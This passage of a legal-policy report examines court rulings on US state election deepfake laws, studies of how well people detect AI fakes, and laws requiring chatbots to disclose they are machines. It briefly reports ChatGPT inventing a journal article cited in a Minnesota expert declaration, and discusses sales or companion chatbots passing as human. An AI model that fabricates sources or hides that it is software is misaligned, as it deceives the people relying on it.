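AB 2655 was the first California law to be struck down. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that Judge John Mendez ruled for the challengers on 5 August 2025. They included Kohls, the satire site The Babylon Bee, the video platform Rumble and Elon Musk's X Corp. The decision rested solely on Section 230, the 1996 federal provision that protects online services from liability for what their users post, according to Particle.news' *Federal Judge Strikes Down California's Election Deepfake Ban*. Mendez did not address the First Amendment arguments, so the law's definition of deceptive content played no part in the ruling.

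California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026. If the Ninth Circuit disagrees with the lower court about Section 230, the definition may still matter. In the challengers' brief, Alliance Defending Freedom (2026) argues that the law places "near impossible burdens" on Rumble and encourages it to remove too much. Under AB 2655, a platform would have to decide whether a reasonable person would take each reported post for an authentic record. A platform that fears liability would probably remove doubtful posts.

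On 29 August 2025, Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the fullest treatment of the constitutional question. The judge first decided how strictly to review the law. AB 2839 singled out speech about candidates, election officials and voting equipment, permitted or prohibited speech based on whether it was true, and punished fakes that might harm a candidate but not those that might help one. A law that discriminates in these ways must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it.

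California met the first requirement, since Mendez accepted that political deepfakes put the integrity of elections at risk, but it failed the second. Defamation, copyright and privacy law already give some remedy to people harmed by a fake, and the state had not shown that fact-checking and counter-speech would fail. The state's expert argued that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast to correct, while the challengers' expert pointed to crowd-sourced corrections on X that were already working at scale. This conflict hurt California because the state had the burden of proof.

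California had also compared the law to fraud and defamation, which the First Amendment does not protect. Mendez rejected the comparison because fraud requires that somebody relied on the lie and was harmed by it, while AB 2839 covered content that was only "reasonably likely" to do harm. Anyone who received such content could sue, and Mendez thought this almost unlimited group of plaintiffs invited malicious lawsuits.

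#### Which words were vague

Mendez also struck the law down as unconstitutionally vague because of its provisions about harm. Whether a video is likely to damage a candidate's "electoral prospects" depends on who watches it. For example, a fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please supporters and repel everybody else. Mendez did not hold that the reasonable-person test was too vague to apply.

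That test still hurt California's case because it widened the law. The state argued that the definition excluded parody, which does not purport to be an authentic record. But it had earlier conceded that a voter could have mistaken the Harris video for real, and at the hearing its lawyer would not say whether the law covered the video. Mendez found that content needed only to "falsely appear" authentic, whether or not it misled anybody, and concluded that much digital parody would break the law.

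California's law required satirists to state that their media "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", in text so large that it would have filled the screen on many videos. Judge Mendez held that this label was compelled speech and would "kill the joke", so it did not make the law constitutional. California offered to drop the size requirement, but Mendez still refused to uphold the rule because it would have required labels on satire but not on more harmful fakes that weren't humorous.

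The injunction protects only the named plaintiffs and does not bar California from enforcing AB 2839 against other speakers, though a prosecutor or private plaintiff who relied on the law would face the same arguments.

### Minnesota: a label changes the answer

Kohls filed a second suit in September 2024, against Minnesota, with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had shared the Harris video. Minnesota's law carries a maximum penalty of five years in prison, and a candidate who breaks it can lose the nomination or office. The district court refused to issue a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law while the case proceeded, and the Eighth Circuit affirmed on 9 February 2026.

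The perception-based definition mattered most in the ruling on Minnesota's election deepfake law, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes at length. The judges held that Kohls had no standing, meaning no personal injury that a court could remedy. Kohls had labelled the video as parody, so a reasonable viewer would not take its statements as fact. The video was therefore not a deep fake, and Kohls had nothing to fear from the law.

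Two federal courts reached opposite conclusions about the same video under similar tests. Mendez asked whether the video could appear authentic and thought it could. The Eighth Circuit considered the video together with its label, in effect turning a realism test into a likely-deception test. The Minnesota text seems to support Mendez's approach, because the words "so realistic" describe the recording and make no exception for labels, as Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute objected. The firm added that the word "PARODY" appeared only in the video's title on YouTube, not in the video itself.

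That reading makes the law narrower and easier to defend, but Kohls cannot fully rely on it. State courts have the final say on what a state statute means, and a Minnesota judge could later decide that the label is irrelevant. The reading also leaves people who share a clip at greater legal risk than the person who made it. Franson had reposted an unlabeled copy from Musk's account, and the Eighth Circuit accepted that Minnesota's law arguably covered this. She therefore had standing, but she lost because she had waited 16 months to challenge a law she voted for in 2023, and the judges found that she had not adequately explained the delay.

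The Eighth Circuit did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. It later denied a rehearing, and the case is on hold for possible coordination with a suit by X Corp., according to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's running account of the case. The same page reports that Minnesota filed an expert declaration arguing that counter-speech is inadequate against deepfakes, and that the declaration cited a journal article ChatGPT had invented. The district court struck the declaration in January 2025. If strict scrutiny depends on proof that counter-speech fails, as it did in California, Minnesota will need better evidence.

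#### X Corp. and the intent requirement

X Corp. sued in 2025, arguing that Minnesota's law violates the Constitution and conflicts with Section 230. The district court paused the constitutional claims in July to await the Kohls appeal and let the Section 230 claim proceed, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025).

In December Judge Laura Provinzino decided that X lacked standing on that claim too. The law applies only to someone who spreads a deepfake intending to injure a candidate or influence an election, and X had offered no evidence that it does so. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reported that X's lawyer admitted this. X's court filings suggested that it was indifferent to why its users posted.

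The intent requirement therefore kept the challenge out of court in this round. AB 2655 had no such protection because it placed duties directly on platforms. Minnesota has since asked the court to dismiss X's amended complaint, arguing that the company still faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

| Ruling | Result | What decided it |
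|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655, August 2025 | Law blocked; appeal pending in March 2026 | Section 230 |
| California AB 2839, August 2025 | Law blocked for the named plaintiffs | Strict scrutiny, the compelled label and vague harm terms |
| X Corp. in Minnesota, December 2025 | No standing on the Section 230 claim | The intent requirement |
| Hawaii Act 191, January 2026 | Law blocked | Strict scrutiny, overbreadth and vague risk terms |
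| Kohls in Minnesota, February 2026 | No standing | The perception-based definition, read with the parody label |
| Franson in Minnesota, February 2026 | No preliminary injunction | Delay in suing |

None of these courts based its decision on the severity of a criminal penalty. Franson is also challenging the Minnesota provision that takes office away from an offending candidate, but no court has ruled on it.

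### Would a narrower or more technical definition have survived?

Supporters of technical definitions can point to the argument over the Harris video. Kohls knew that an AI system had produced the voice, but nobody could confidently predict how a reasonable viewer would react to it. Under a definition based on the use of AI, speakers would at least know in advance whether they were covered.

Hawaii's law is a partial test of this argument, because its definition required content both to give a reasonable viewer a mistaken belief and to be made with one of several listed techniques. The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who posts political satire, challenged the law. Judge Shanlyn Park permanently blocked it on 30 January 2026, three days before it was due to apply to that year's elections. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting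 Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the two sides did not dispute that the challengers' content met the technical condition. But the judge criticised the last item on the list, "digital technology", an undefined term that could cover even a trivial alteration to an image.

Legislators could have deleted that item, but the rest of the judgment would still have applied. Hawaii conceded that the law regulated speech by subject, and the law treated broadcasters more leniently than other speakers. The judge found that voter education and existing laws were less restrictive alternatives. She also found the central prohibition vague because it required speakers to assess the "risk" that a post would harm a candidate or change a vote. *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (Calvert, 2026) described the law as an overly broad response to the problem.

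A definition with no perceptual element would have been clearer but probably harder to defend. It would cover even an obvious AI-drawn cartoon, so a ban would restrict even more speech that deceives nobody. In the Hawaii case, the challengers' expert testified that written misinformation can also be convincing, memorable and quick to spread. If so, a state has trouble explaining why it bans a false video but permits the same falsehood in text. The state's expert disagreed, and courts have not settled the point.

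The more promising changes concern the harm. In the AB 2839 ruling, Mendez suggested that California could limit its law to false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation, or to false statements about when, where and how to vote. It could also allow only candidates actually harmed by the speech to sue. These changes would leave the definition of a deepfake alone and bring the law closer to fraud and defamation, but also closer to existing law. Hawaii, for instance, already had an offence of knowingly spreading false information about the time, place or means of voting.

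A technical definition may fare better in court when the law imposes only a light duty. AB 2355 applies to political committees, which already have to disclose who pays for their advertisements, and courts review campaign-finance disclosures less strictly than bans. Mendez refused to apply that less strict review to AB 2839, partly because its labels intruded on creative work. The argument for less strict review would be stronger for a committee's paid advertisement than for a satirist's video. But the Ninth Circuit has applied strict scrutiny to other noncommercial disclosure requirements, so AB 2355 is not certain to survive a challenge.

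### Two federal agencies and the New Hampshire robocalls

California's legislators cited, among other evidence, a case of false information about voting itself. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received phone calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the calls.

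The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, responded on 8 February by ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The Act restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. This is a technical test, so it covers an unconvincing voice clone but not a convincing human impressionist speaking live.

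The Act is on firmer constitutional ground than the state laws because its restriction applies regardless of whether a call concerns an election or is true. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down an exception for calls collecting government debts because it favoured one subject over others, but kept the general restriction, even for political callers. A law that uses a technical definition can therefore survive review when it is neutral about content. The robocall law can be neutral because it protects people from unwanted calls. Legislators who want to stop a false video of a candidate cannot avoid regulating content so easily, because they are concerned with the falsehood itself.

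The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from, under a different law from the one its ruling interpreted. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

The advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign-finance law, to write a rule on deceptive AI in campaign advertisements. In September 2024 the FEC declined and instead issued an interpretation that an existing federal prohibition applies whatever technology a campaign uses. That prohibition bars candidates and their agents from fraudulently misrepresenting themselves as acting for an opponent on a matter that damages the opponent.

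The FEC's reading does not need updating when AI improves, and it does not require the agency to define AI. Its limits come from the old statute, which does not cover an independent satirist such as Kohls. It also may not cover a campaign that fakes an opponent's confession and runs the clip openly under its own name, because the campaign is not pretending to act for the opponent. The FCC's reading depends on a telephone call, so it would not apply to the same cloned voice in a social media post.

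### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns were using synthetic video of opponents more than a year before the midterm elections of November 2026. In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign organisation, published an AI-generated video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer saying "every day gets better for us" about a government shutdown. Schumer had said those words to a news outlet, but not on camera.

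The video would probably meet a realism test, since a reasonable person could take it for footage. It is much less likely to mislead anyone about what Schumer said. Minnesota's definition refers to "speech or conduct" that did not occur, and could be read to include the video or to exclude it. The Texas, Minnesota and California laws would not have applied in any case, because the committee published the video long before the periods they cover began.

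State law varied widely by the time those periods opened. Park's injunction blocked Hawaii's law before its 2026 season started. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported in February that Minnesota could keep enforcing its ban while the lawsuits continued. In California, the rules depended on the speaker, because Mendez's order on AB 2839 protected Kohls, The Babylon Bee and one other named plaintiff.

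In all of the state cases, the speakers and platforms sued before anyone had enforced the laws against them. The judges therefore assessed what the definitions might cover without a defendant, a jury or evidence of what voters had believed. The timing favoured the challengers in Hawaii, where the state would not rule out enforcing its law against them. In Minnesota it has so far favoured the state, which can keep a broad criminal law in force while arguing that the challengers are in no danger of prosecution.

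## What happens to these tests when people cannot spot fakes

Many studies have tested whether people can spot fakes, usually by giving them a mix of real and AI-made items and asking which are which. When half the items are fake, someone who only guesses will be right about 50% of the time.

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers. According to the summary in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), the 86,155 participants had an overall accuracy of 55.5% and did best with audio, at 62%. Microsoft reported in 2025 that about 12,500 people who took its online "Real or Not" quiz judged 62% of the images correctly. But *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a systematic review of 40 studies, found that accuracy varied widely and that researchers measured it in different ways.

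### Images

AI images have become harder for people to spot as the generators have improved. US adults recognised about 71% of images from early versions of the generator Midjourney, but only 54% of images from models released since 2025, according to Das's *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, published by the research group Epoch AI.

The choice of images also affects the result. Participants in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) recognised 76% of AI images and 74% of real photographs, but their accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32% to 99%. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used only difficult cases, and its 165 users averaged 54% accuracy.

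The study closest to a legal setting is *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), in which 136 lay people each judged whether 20 photographs were real. Half were. The photographs were of the kind that people submit in small disputes, such as pictures of damaged parcels, spoiled food and dented cars. Participants were right 64.8% of the time. They spotted 93.0% of the images from the weakest of six generators and 48.5% of those from the strongest. They also took 35.8% of the real photographs for fakes, including just over half of the real receipts. Responses that took longer were not more accurate. The fastest fifth were right 72.0% of the time, and the slowest fifth, which typically took two minutes, were right 60.6% of the time.

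### Voices

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 speakers with ElevenLabs, the service that produced the fake Biden robocall. They asked 300 listeners whether single recordings were real or artificial, and the listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. Another 304 listeners heard two recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they said yes about 80% of the time. Much like somebody answering the phone, this second group had not been told that some of the voices were artificial.

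Müller and Choong ran the largest listening study so far, an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments on recordings from 138 speech systems and on real speech. They compared the results with a 2021 round of the same game, which had 472 players and 13 systems. Accuracy on fakes hardly changed, from 72.9% in 2021 to 71.2%, while accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Players found commercial systems hardest, recognising 61.3% of their output as fake.

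*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller test, in which 22 people heard recordings of scam-call scripts and correctly judged whether the voice was human or AI only 37.5% of the time. That is too few people for a reliable figure, but they erred in both directions. Most listeners took six of the eight AI recordings for human and five of the eight human recordings for AI.

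Practice helps a little. Müller and Choong's players, who were told the right answer after every recording, were right 67.0% of the time in their first five rounds and 71.0% after more than 15. But listeners in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* got no better at telling AI voices from real ones after brief training.

### Video

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 silent clips, half of them real, to 87 untrained viewers, who were right 60% of the time. They recognised as fake 79% of the clips that software had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those generated from a written description.

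In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed silent five-second clips of one person speaking to about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers recognised 52.6% of the clips from seven recent generators as fake, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other collections, which consist largely of altered faces and lip movements. Accuracy on real clips was similar in all three collections, and was 76.0% in the new one.

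One generator's clips, which started from the first frame of a real video, were especially hard to identify as fake. Viewers called them fake 25.2% of the time and called real clips fake 24.0% of the time. Viewers who see no difference would call both fake equally often, so this comparison roughly measures whether the clips are "indistinguishable", the word used in the PROTECT Act and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, though it rests on only 107 answers.

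People do better in some conditions. *What I See is What I Hear* (Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compared people of different hearing abilities and found accuracy between 84% and 87% on clips with audiovisual manipulation. Barrington and colleagues cite a large study in which people separated real political speeches from fabricated ones at least 80% of the time, and point out that most listeners know those speakers well. Voters may therefore be harder to fool about a president than about a candidate for the county council, whose voice few of them have heard.

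Outside the laboratory, many people do not examine a recording. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed comments on a tweet containing a fake recording of Sudan's General al-Burhan. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned the use of AI. Commenters mostly judged the recording by who had posted it and whether the story suited their politics.

### Why most flags are wrong

When fakes are rare, people who are poor at spotting them wrongly flag more real clips for each fake they catch. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 clips are fake and that viewers correctly judge 60% of the fake clips and 60% of the real ones. They flag 60 of the fakes, but they also flag 360 of the 900 real clips. Only 60 of the 420 flags, or one in seven, are correct.

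The result depends heavily on the proportion of fakes. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. At that rate, the same viewers would flag 300 fakes and 200 real clips, so three in five flags would be correct. The table uses the original assumption of one fake in ten and the accuracy that researchers measured.

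| Study | Medium | Fakes recognised | Real items accepted | Flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Characterizing Photorealism* | Images | 76% | 74% | 25% |
| Tan and colleagues | Images | 65.4% | 64.2% | 17% |
| Barrington and colleagues | Voices | 60.8% | 67.4% | 17% |
| Müller and Choong, 2021 round | Voices | 72.9% | 72.7% | 23% |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 round | Voices | 71.2% | 64.1% | 18% |
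| Sarfraz and colleagues | Video | 57% | 64% | 15% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Video | 52.6% | 76.0% | 20% |

A law that relies on user reports, as California's AB 2655 did, would face the same problem. If users reported whatever looked fake to them, most reports would be about real footage. Reports from people who know that an event never happened, such as the candidate in the video, would be more reliable.

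Detection software does not yet solve the problem. Müller and Choong's detector was right on 94.5% of recordings, which would mean that about two in three of the recordings it flagged as fake were fake. But most of the video detectors Shykula and colleagues tested performed close to chance on the new clips.

### How the tests drift

The detection studies give some indication of how far perception tests have drifted, and in which direction.

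#### More content looks real

A statute may cover a clip if a reasonable person would think it an authentic record. If generators now make clips that ordinary people cannot tell from recordings, nearly every lifelike AI clip of a real person meets that condition, including the harmless ones. Which of these clips the statute covers then depends on the rest of its definition. In the California and Hawaii election laws, it would have depended on the provisions on harm to candidates, which the judges found vague.

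The evidence for this effect is good, at least for images and video. In the experiment by Shykula and colleagues, viewers judged most clips to be real in six of the ten sets from recent generators, but for only four of the 28 fakery methods in the two other collections. Viewers still spotted fakes from two of the recent generators about three-quarters of the time, so "nearly every clip" is an overstatement today.

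The drift also depends on how many viewers a fake must fool. If the law requires a majority, it has only recently covered many of the clips. Under a standard like the FTC's "significant minority", the change is smaller, because a quarter or more of viewers already believed the fakes in the two other collections. The EU's "a person" standard, on the Commission's broad reading, probably covered most of these clips from the start.

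Realism also depends on what a clip shows. Better rendering will not make the mayor on the dragon look more authentic. The studies used ordinary scenes, such as people talking, landscapes and broken appliances, so they provide little evidence about parody with an absurd premise. They provide more evidence about deadpan satire such as the cheese announcement, which better generators do bring into scope.

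Wider coverage sometimes suits a law's purpose. As generators improve, fewer sexual forgeries will be crude enough to escape the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

#### Fewer fakes are obvious

Some laws remove or reduce a duty when something is obviously artificial, as the EU's AI Act does for evident satire and obvious chatbots. If people recognize the artificiality by visible flaws, the exemption will cover fewer cases as those flaws disappear, even if the law and the satire stay the same.

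Obviousness is hard to establish because nearly everybody has to notice the fake. A few images in *Characterizing Photorealism* met this condition, with detection rates of up to 99%. But the early Midjourney images in Das's comparison already went undetected in about 29% of judgments, so visible flaws had probably stopped being a safe basis for the exemption before the latest generators appeared. A fake can still be obvious from its subject, as with the Commission's example of a sphinx over the Eiffel Tower, or from its source, as with a well-known satire account, but only while the source stays attached to the clip.

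A law's wording matters most for a clip that half the audience recognises as fake, because the clip is neither obviously fake nor convincing to most people. A law that covers only convincing fakes might leave it out, while a law that covers all AI depictions except obvious ones would include it.

#### Viewers distrust everything

The tests could instead come to cover less content. If people learn that any recording may be synthetic, they may stop believing recordings in general. Even a flawless fake would then deceive nobody, and a law that covers only content that "would falsely appear" authentic might no longer apply to it.

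The fall in accuracy on real speech between Müller and Choong's two rounds is the best evidence that such distrust is growing. The comparison is imperfect because the players chose to take part and the 2026 round used different real recordings, some of which may have sounded worse. In earlier survey experiments, voters who read about deepfakes also became more likely to disbelieve both real and manipulated videos, but no better at telling them apart.

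Even so, distrust has not yet reduced the share of fakes that people believe. Listeners took 27.1% of the fakes for real in 2021 and 28.8% in 2026. If they had only become warier of all recordings, they would have rejected more of the fakes, so the fakes probably improved at the same time and the two changes cancelled out. On those averages, a law covering any recording that a quarter of listeners believed would have applied in both years.

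Video viewers still tend to believe that clips are real. In the study by Shykula and colleagues, they judged about three-quarters of the real clips and nearly half of the new fakes to be real. In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers answered "AI" for 57% of the AI clips and 36% of the real ones, or a little under half the time overall. These averages do not support the paper's reported bias towards assuming that clips are synthetic, although viewers did take about half of the real landscapes for AI.

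If distrust did eventually narrow these laws, the clips they no longer covered might still do harm. In *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 people, viewers gave a deepfake of a politician low credibility ratings but still came away with a false belief and a worse opinion of the politician. A test that depends on whether people find a clip authentic would miss that kind of harm.

### A legal norm or a survey average

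Defenders of perception tests can answer that the reasonable person is a legal norm, so surveys of what people believe cannot change it. The law already disregards the few who think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. If half the public came to regard every recording as fake, a court could hold that a reasonable person still accepts an ordinary-looking video unless something gives cause for doubt. This largely answers the worry about distrust, because rejecting every recording without looking at the evidence is no more careful than believing every recording without looking.

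The reasonable-person standard is less able to keep these tests from covering more content when people cannot spot fakes. A court can expect a reasonable viewer to read the caption, notice whose account posted a clip and hesitate over an unlikely story. The Eighth Circuit did something similar when it read the Harris video together with its parody label. But a court cannot sensibly expect viewers to use a skill that nobody has. When viewers doubt a fake as often as they doubt real footage, looking more closely at the picture will not help them, and the reasonable person must be fooled too.

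The norm also depends partly on what actual people think. The FTC consults consumer surveys, and the PROTECT Act's "ordinary person" sounds closer to an average person than to an ideal one.

A survey is only useful, though, if it reflects how viewers would have judged the clip when it appeared. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes its results as a time-stamped snapshot, covering generators available in July 2025. A clip may reach trial two years after it was published, when viewers know more about AI and the generator that made it looks dated. A survey conducted then would probably understate how convincing the clip was when it appeared.

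### The liar's dividend and the courts

Doubt about recordings also helps people caught in genuine ones, who can dismiss real footage as fake because everybody knows that convincing fakes exist. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend" in 2019.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians can keep support by falsely calling real scandals misinformation. In five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, they presented real scandals involving four former politicians, as text or video, along with invented replies in which the politician called the story misinformation. The false denials increased support when the scandal was presented as text. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false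 denial. The denials mostly failed when the scandal was presented as video, except for a claim in November 2022 that rallied supporters against the politician's opponents. They did not generally reduce trust in the media.

Those experiments took place in 2021 and 2022, before today's video generators existed. For *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in a German-language sample a genuine clip of an American politician slurring a speech in early 2024. Some then read the politician's false claim that the clip was a deepfake, and others read an apology. Participants rated the politician's leadership above 4 out of 7 after the false claim and about 3 after the apology. Those who read the false claim were also more inclined to think the clip was fake.

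The two results are compatible. Schiff and colleagues compared denying a video with staying silent, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with apologising, which confirms the offence, so part of the gain in the German study may have come from avoiding a confession. The German study still shows that a false denial can make people doubt authentic video, at least when they are unfamiliar with the politician.

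In court, denying that evidence is real can have procedural value even if the denial does not persuade the judges. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), on the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who responds to a video of an unlawful order by claiming that somebody cloned the audio.

A perception test gives a court little help in deciding whether a video is authentic. Suppose a candidate sues over a damaging video under a law on content that would "falsely appear" authentic, and the publisher replies that the video is real. Both sides agree that it looks real, but they disagree about the word "falsely", which depends on whether the event happened and how the recording was made. A reasonable viewer's impression cannot settle that, so the court needs technical evidence even though the definition appears to depend on perception.

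Lay judgment is a poor substitute, since Tan and colleagues' participants would have rejected more than a third of the genuine photographs. Four AI models given the same test made the opposite mistake. They rejected no real photographs, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from the strongest generator, so a verdict of "real" was weak evidence that an image was genuine. Because people and models mostly erred on different images, Tan and colleagues recommend combining trained reviewers, AI screening and provenance records.

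## Human-likeness and the duty to say a chatbot is a machine

Legislators have applied perception tests to conversations as well as recordings. Under some laws, a company has to tell people that its chatbot is software if they would otherwise take it for a human. Other laws require the same notice when the company meant to mislead people, when a user asks, or whenever somebody uses a certain kind of product. The choice among these rules matters more now that chatbots can pass for people in text.

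### What triggers the notice

| Law | In force | What triggers the notice | Who must give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 | July 2019 | Intent to mislead people about the bot's artificial identity, in order to deceive them in a sale or an election | Anyone using an automated online account |
| Utah's AI disclosure law | May 2024, amended 2025 | A clear question from the customer; some professionals must also volunteer the fact in high-risk dealings | Businesses using generative AI with consumers |
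| Maine's chatbot law | September 2025 | A reasonable consumer might believe they are dealing with a human | Anyone using a chatbot or similar technology in trade with consumers |
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | Use alone, with a notice at the start and at least every three hours | Operators of AI companions |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | A reasonable person would be misled; for known minors, use alone | Operators of companion chatbots |
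| China's interim measures | July 2026 | Use alone, with extra reminders if the user shows signs of dependence | Providers of "continuous emotional interaction" |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | August 2026 | Use alone, unless it is obvious that the system is AI | Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people |

SB 1001 has the narrowest trigger. It applies only when whoever uses the bot intends to mislead people about what it is in order to deceive them about the content of the conversation. A shop whose sales bot poses as a person named "Emma" but describes the goods accurately has probably not broken this law, because it deceives customers only about the bot's identity.

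In Utah, a business generally has to disclose that its chatbot is a machine only if the customer asks. This trigger is the easiest to check, since an investigator can ask the bot and keep the transcript. But people ask only if they suspect something, so they will rarely ask the most convincing bots.

Maine's law covers chatbots and "any other computer technology", so nobody has to establish whether the software counts as AI. The California Legislature's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), applies a similar reasonable-person test. Operators of companion chatbots must give a "clear and conspicuous notification" if a reasonable person would be misled into believing that the chatbot is human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

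Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires notice by default, and a provider who relies on the exception for obvious cases must show that it applies. In California, a user who sues would normally have to prove that a reasonable person would have been misled. If half of a chatbot's users think it is human, its provider clearly owes them a notice in the EU, but a Californian jury could decide either way.

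The law firm ZwillGen describes California's notice as similar to requirements in Colorado, Utah, Maine and the EU. The notices are much alike, but the laws require them in different circumstances. A company could have to notify every user in the EU but, in Utah, only customers who ask.

#### The changes of 2026

In July 2026, the EU postponed several parts of the AI Act, but not Article 50(1), through an amending law known as the digital omnibus. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026), the only transparency duty the law deferred for existing systems was the machine-readable marking of AI content, until 2 December. Since 2 August, providers have therefore had to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The enforcement powers of the Commission and national authorities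 began the same day.

California changed its law in September. The act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps the reasonable-person trigger but deletes SB 243's extra duties towards known minors, including a reminder every three hours. From 1 July 2027, operators who admit children must tell them that they are dealing with AI, whatever the children believe, and repeat the notice during long conversations. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion. An operator that does not determine its users' ages must give these protections to everyone, including adults.

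The act delays the new duties but not the deletion, which would normally take effect on 1 January 2027. For six months after that, minors in California would apparently receive a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled.

### Products defined by their likeness to humans

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" in natural language and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It adds that a system may do this by showing anthropomorphic (human-like) features and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. This wording dates from 2025, and SB 867, which became law on 10 September 2026, amends the section containing it, according to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026).

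This definition depends on a capability, but that capability is an effect on people, so whether software can meet someone's social needs depends partly on how lonely that person is. ZwillGen concluded that the law's obligations apply to any system able to serve a user's social or emotional needs, even if its maker intended it for something else. On that reading, the definition has probably already widened in scope, since most general chatbots can now hold a sympathetic conversation well enough to qualify.

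The definition is narrow in large part because of its exclusions. One removes bots used "only" for customer service, technical assistance, productivity and a few similar business purposes. Another removes video-game characters that cannot discuss mental health or other topics outside the game. Stand-alone voice-controlled speakers are excluded only if they neither sustain a relationship nor produce output likely to elicit an emotional response. The speaker exclusion therefore depends partly on the listener's likely feelings, whereas the customer-service exclusion applies however human the bot sounds.

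New York's law gives more weight to design. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A developer can check for these features without surveying anyone. But a developer might avoid the law by removing one of them, such as the unprompted questions, while users stay just as attached.

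#### China's final text

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on human-like interactive AI in December 2025, in *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025). Article 2 covered products that simulate human personality traits, thinking patterns and communication styles and engage in "emotional interaction" with people. Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026) described the category as including personalised virtual assistants and interactive chatbots as well as companions.

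The regulator and four other government departments issued the final measures on 10 April 2026. They apply to services that simulate those same traits to provide "continuous emotional interaction" (Jiang, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, 2026). The added word "continuous" excludes a single sympathetic exchange. The final text also explicitly excludes services such as customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, as long as they involve no continuous emotional interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

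Providers must tell every user that they are dealing with AI. According to Latham & Watkins, if a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the provider must also display pop-up reminders that the content comes from AI and, after every two consecutive hours, a notice of how long the user has been talking. Providers therefore have to monitor conversations to know when these additional duties apply. The fines are modest, at up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious violations and twice that if the violation harms somebody's life or health.

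Neither "emotional" nor "continuous" has an obvious threshold. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) found that the measures' core concepts still needed better definitions, and proposed a general clause with a list of examples.

#### Three products under these definitions

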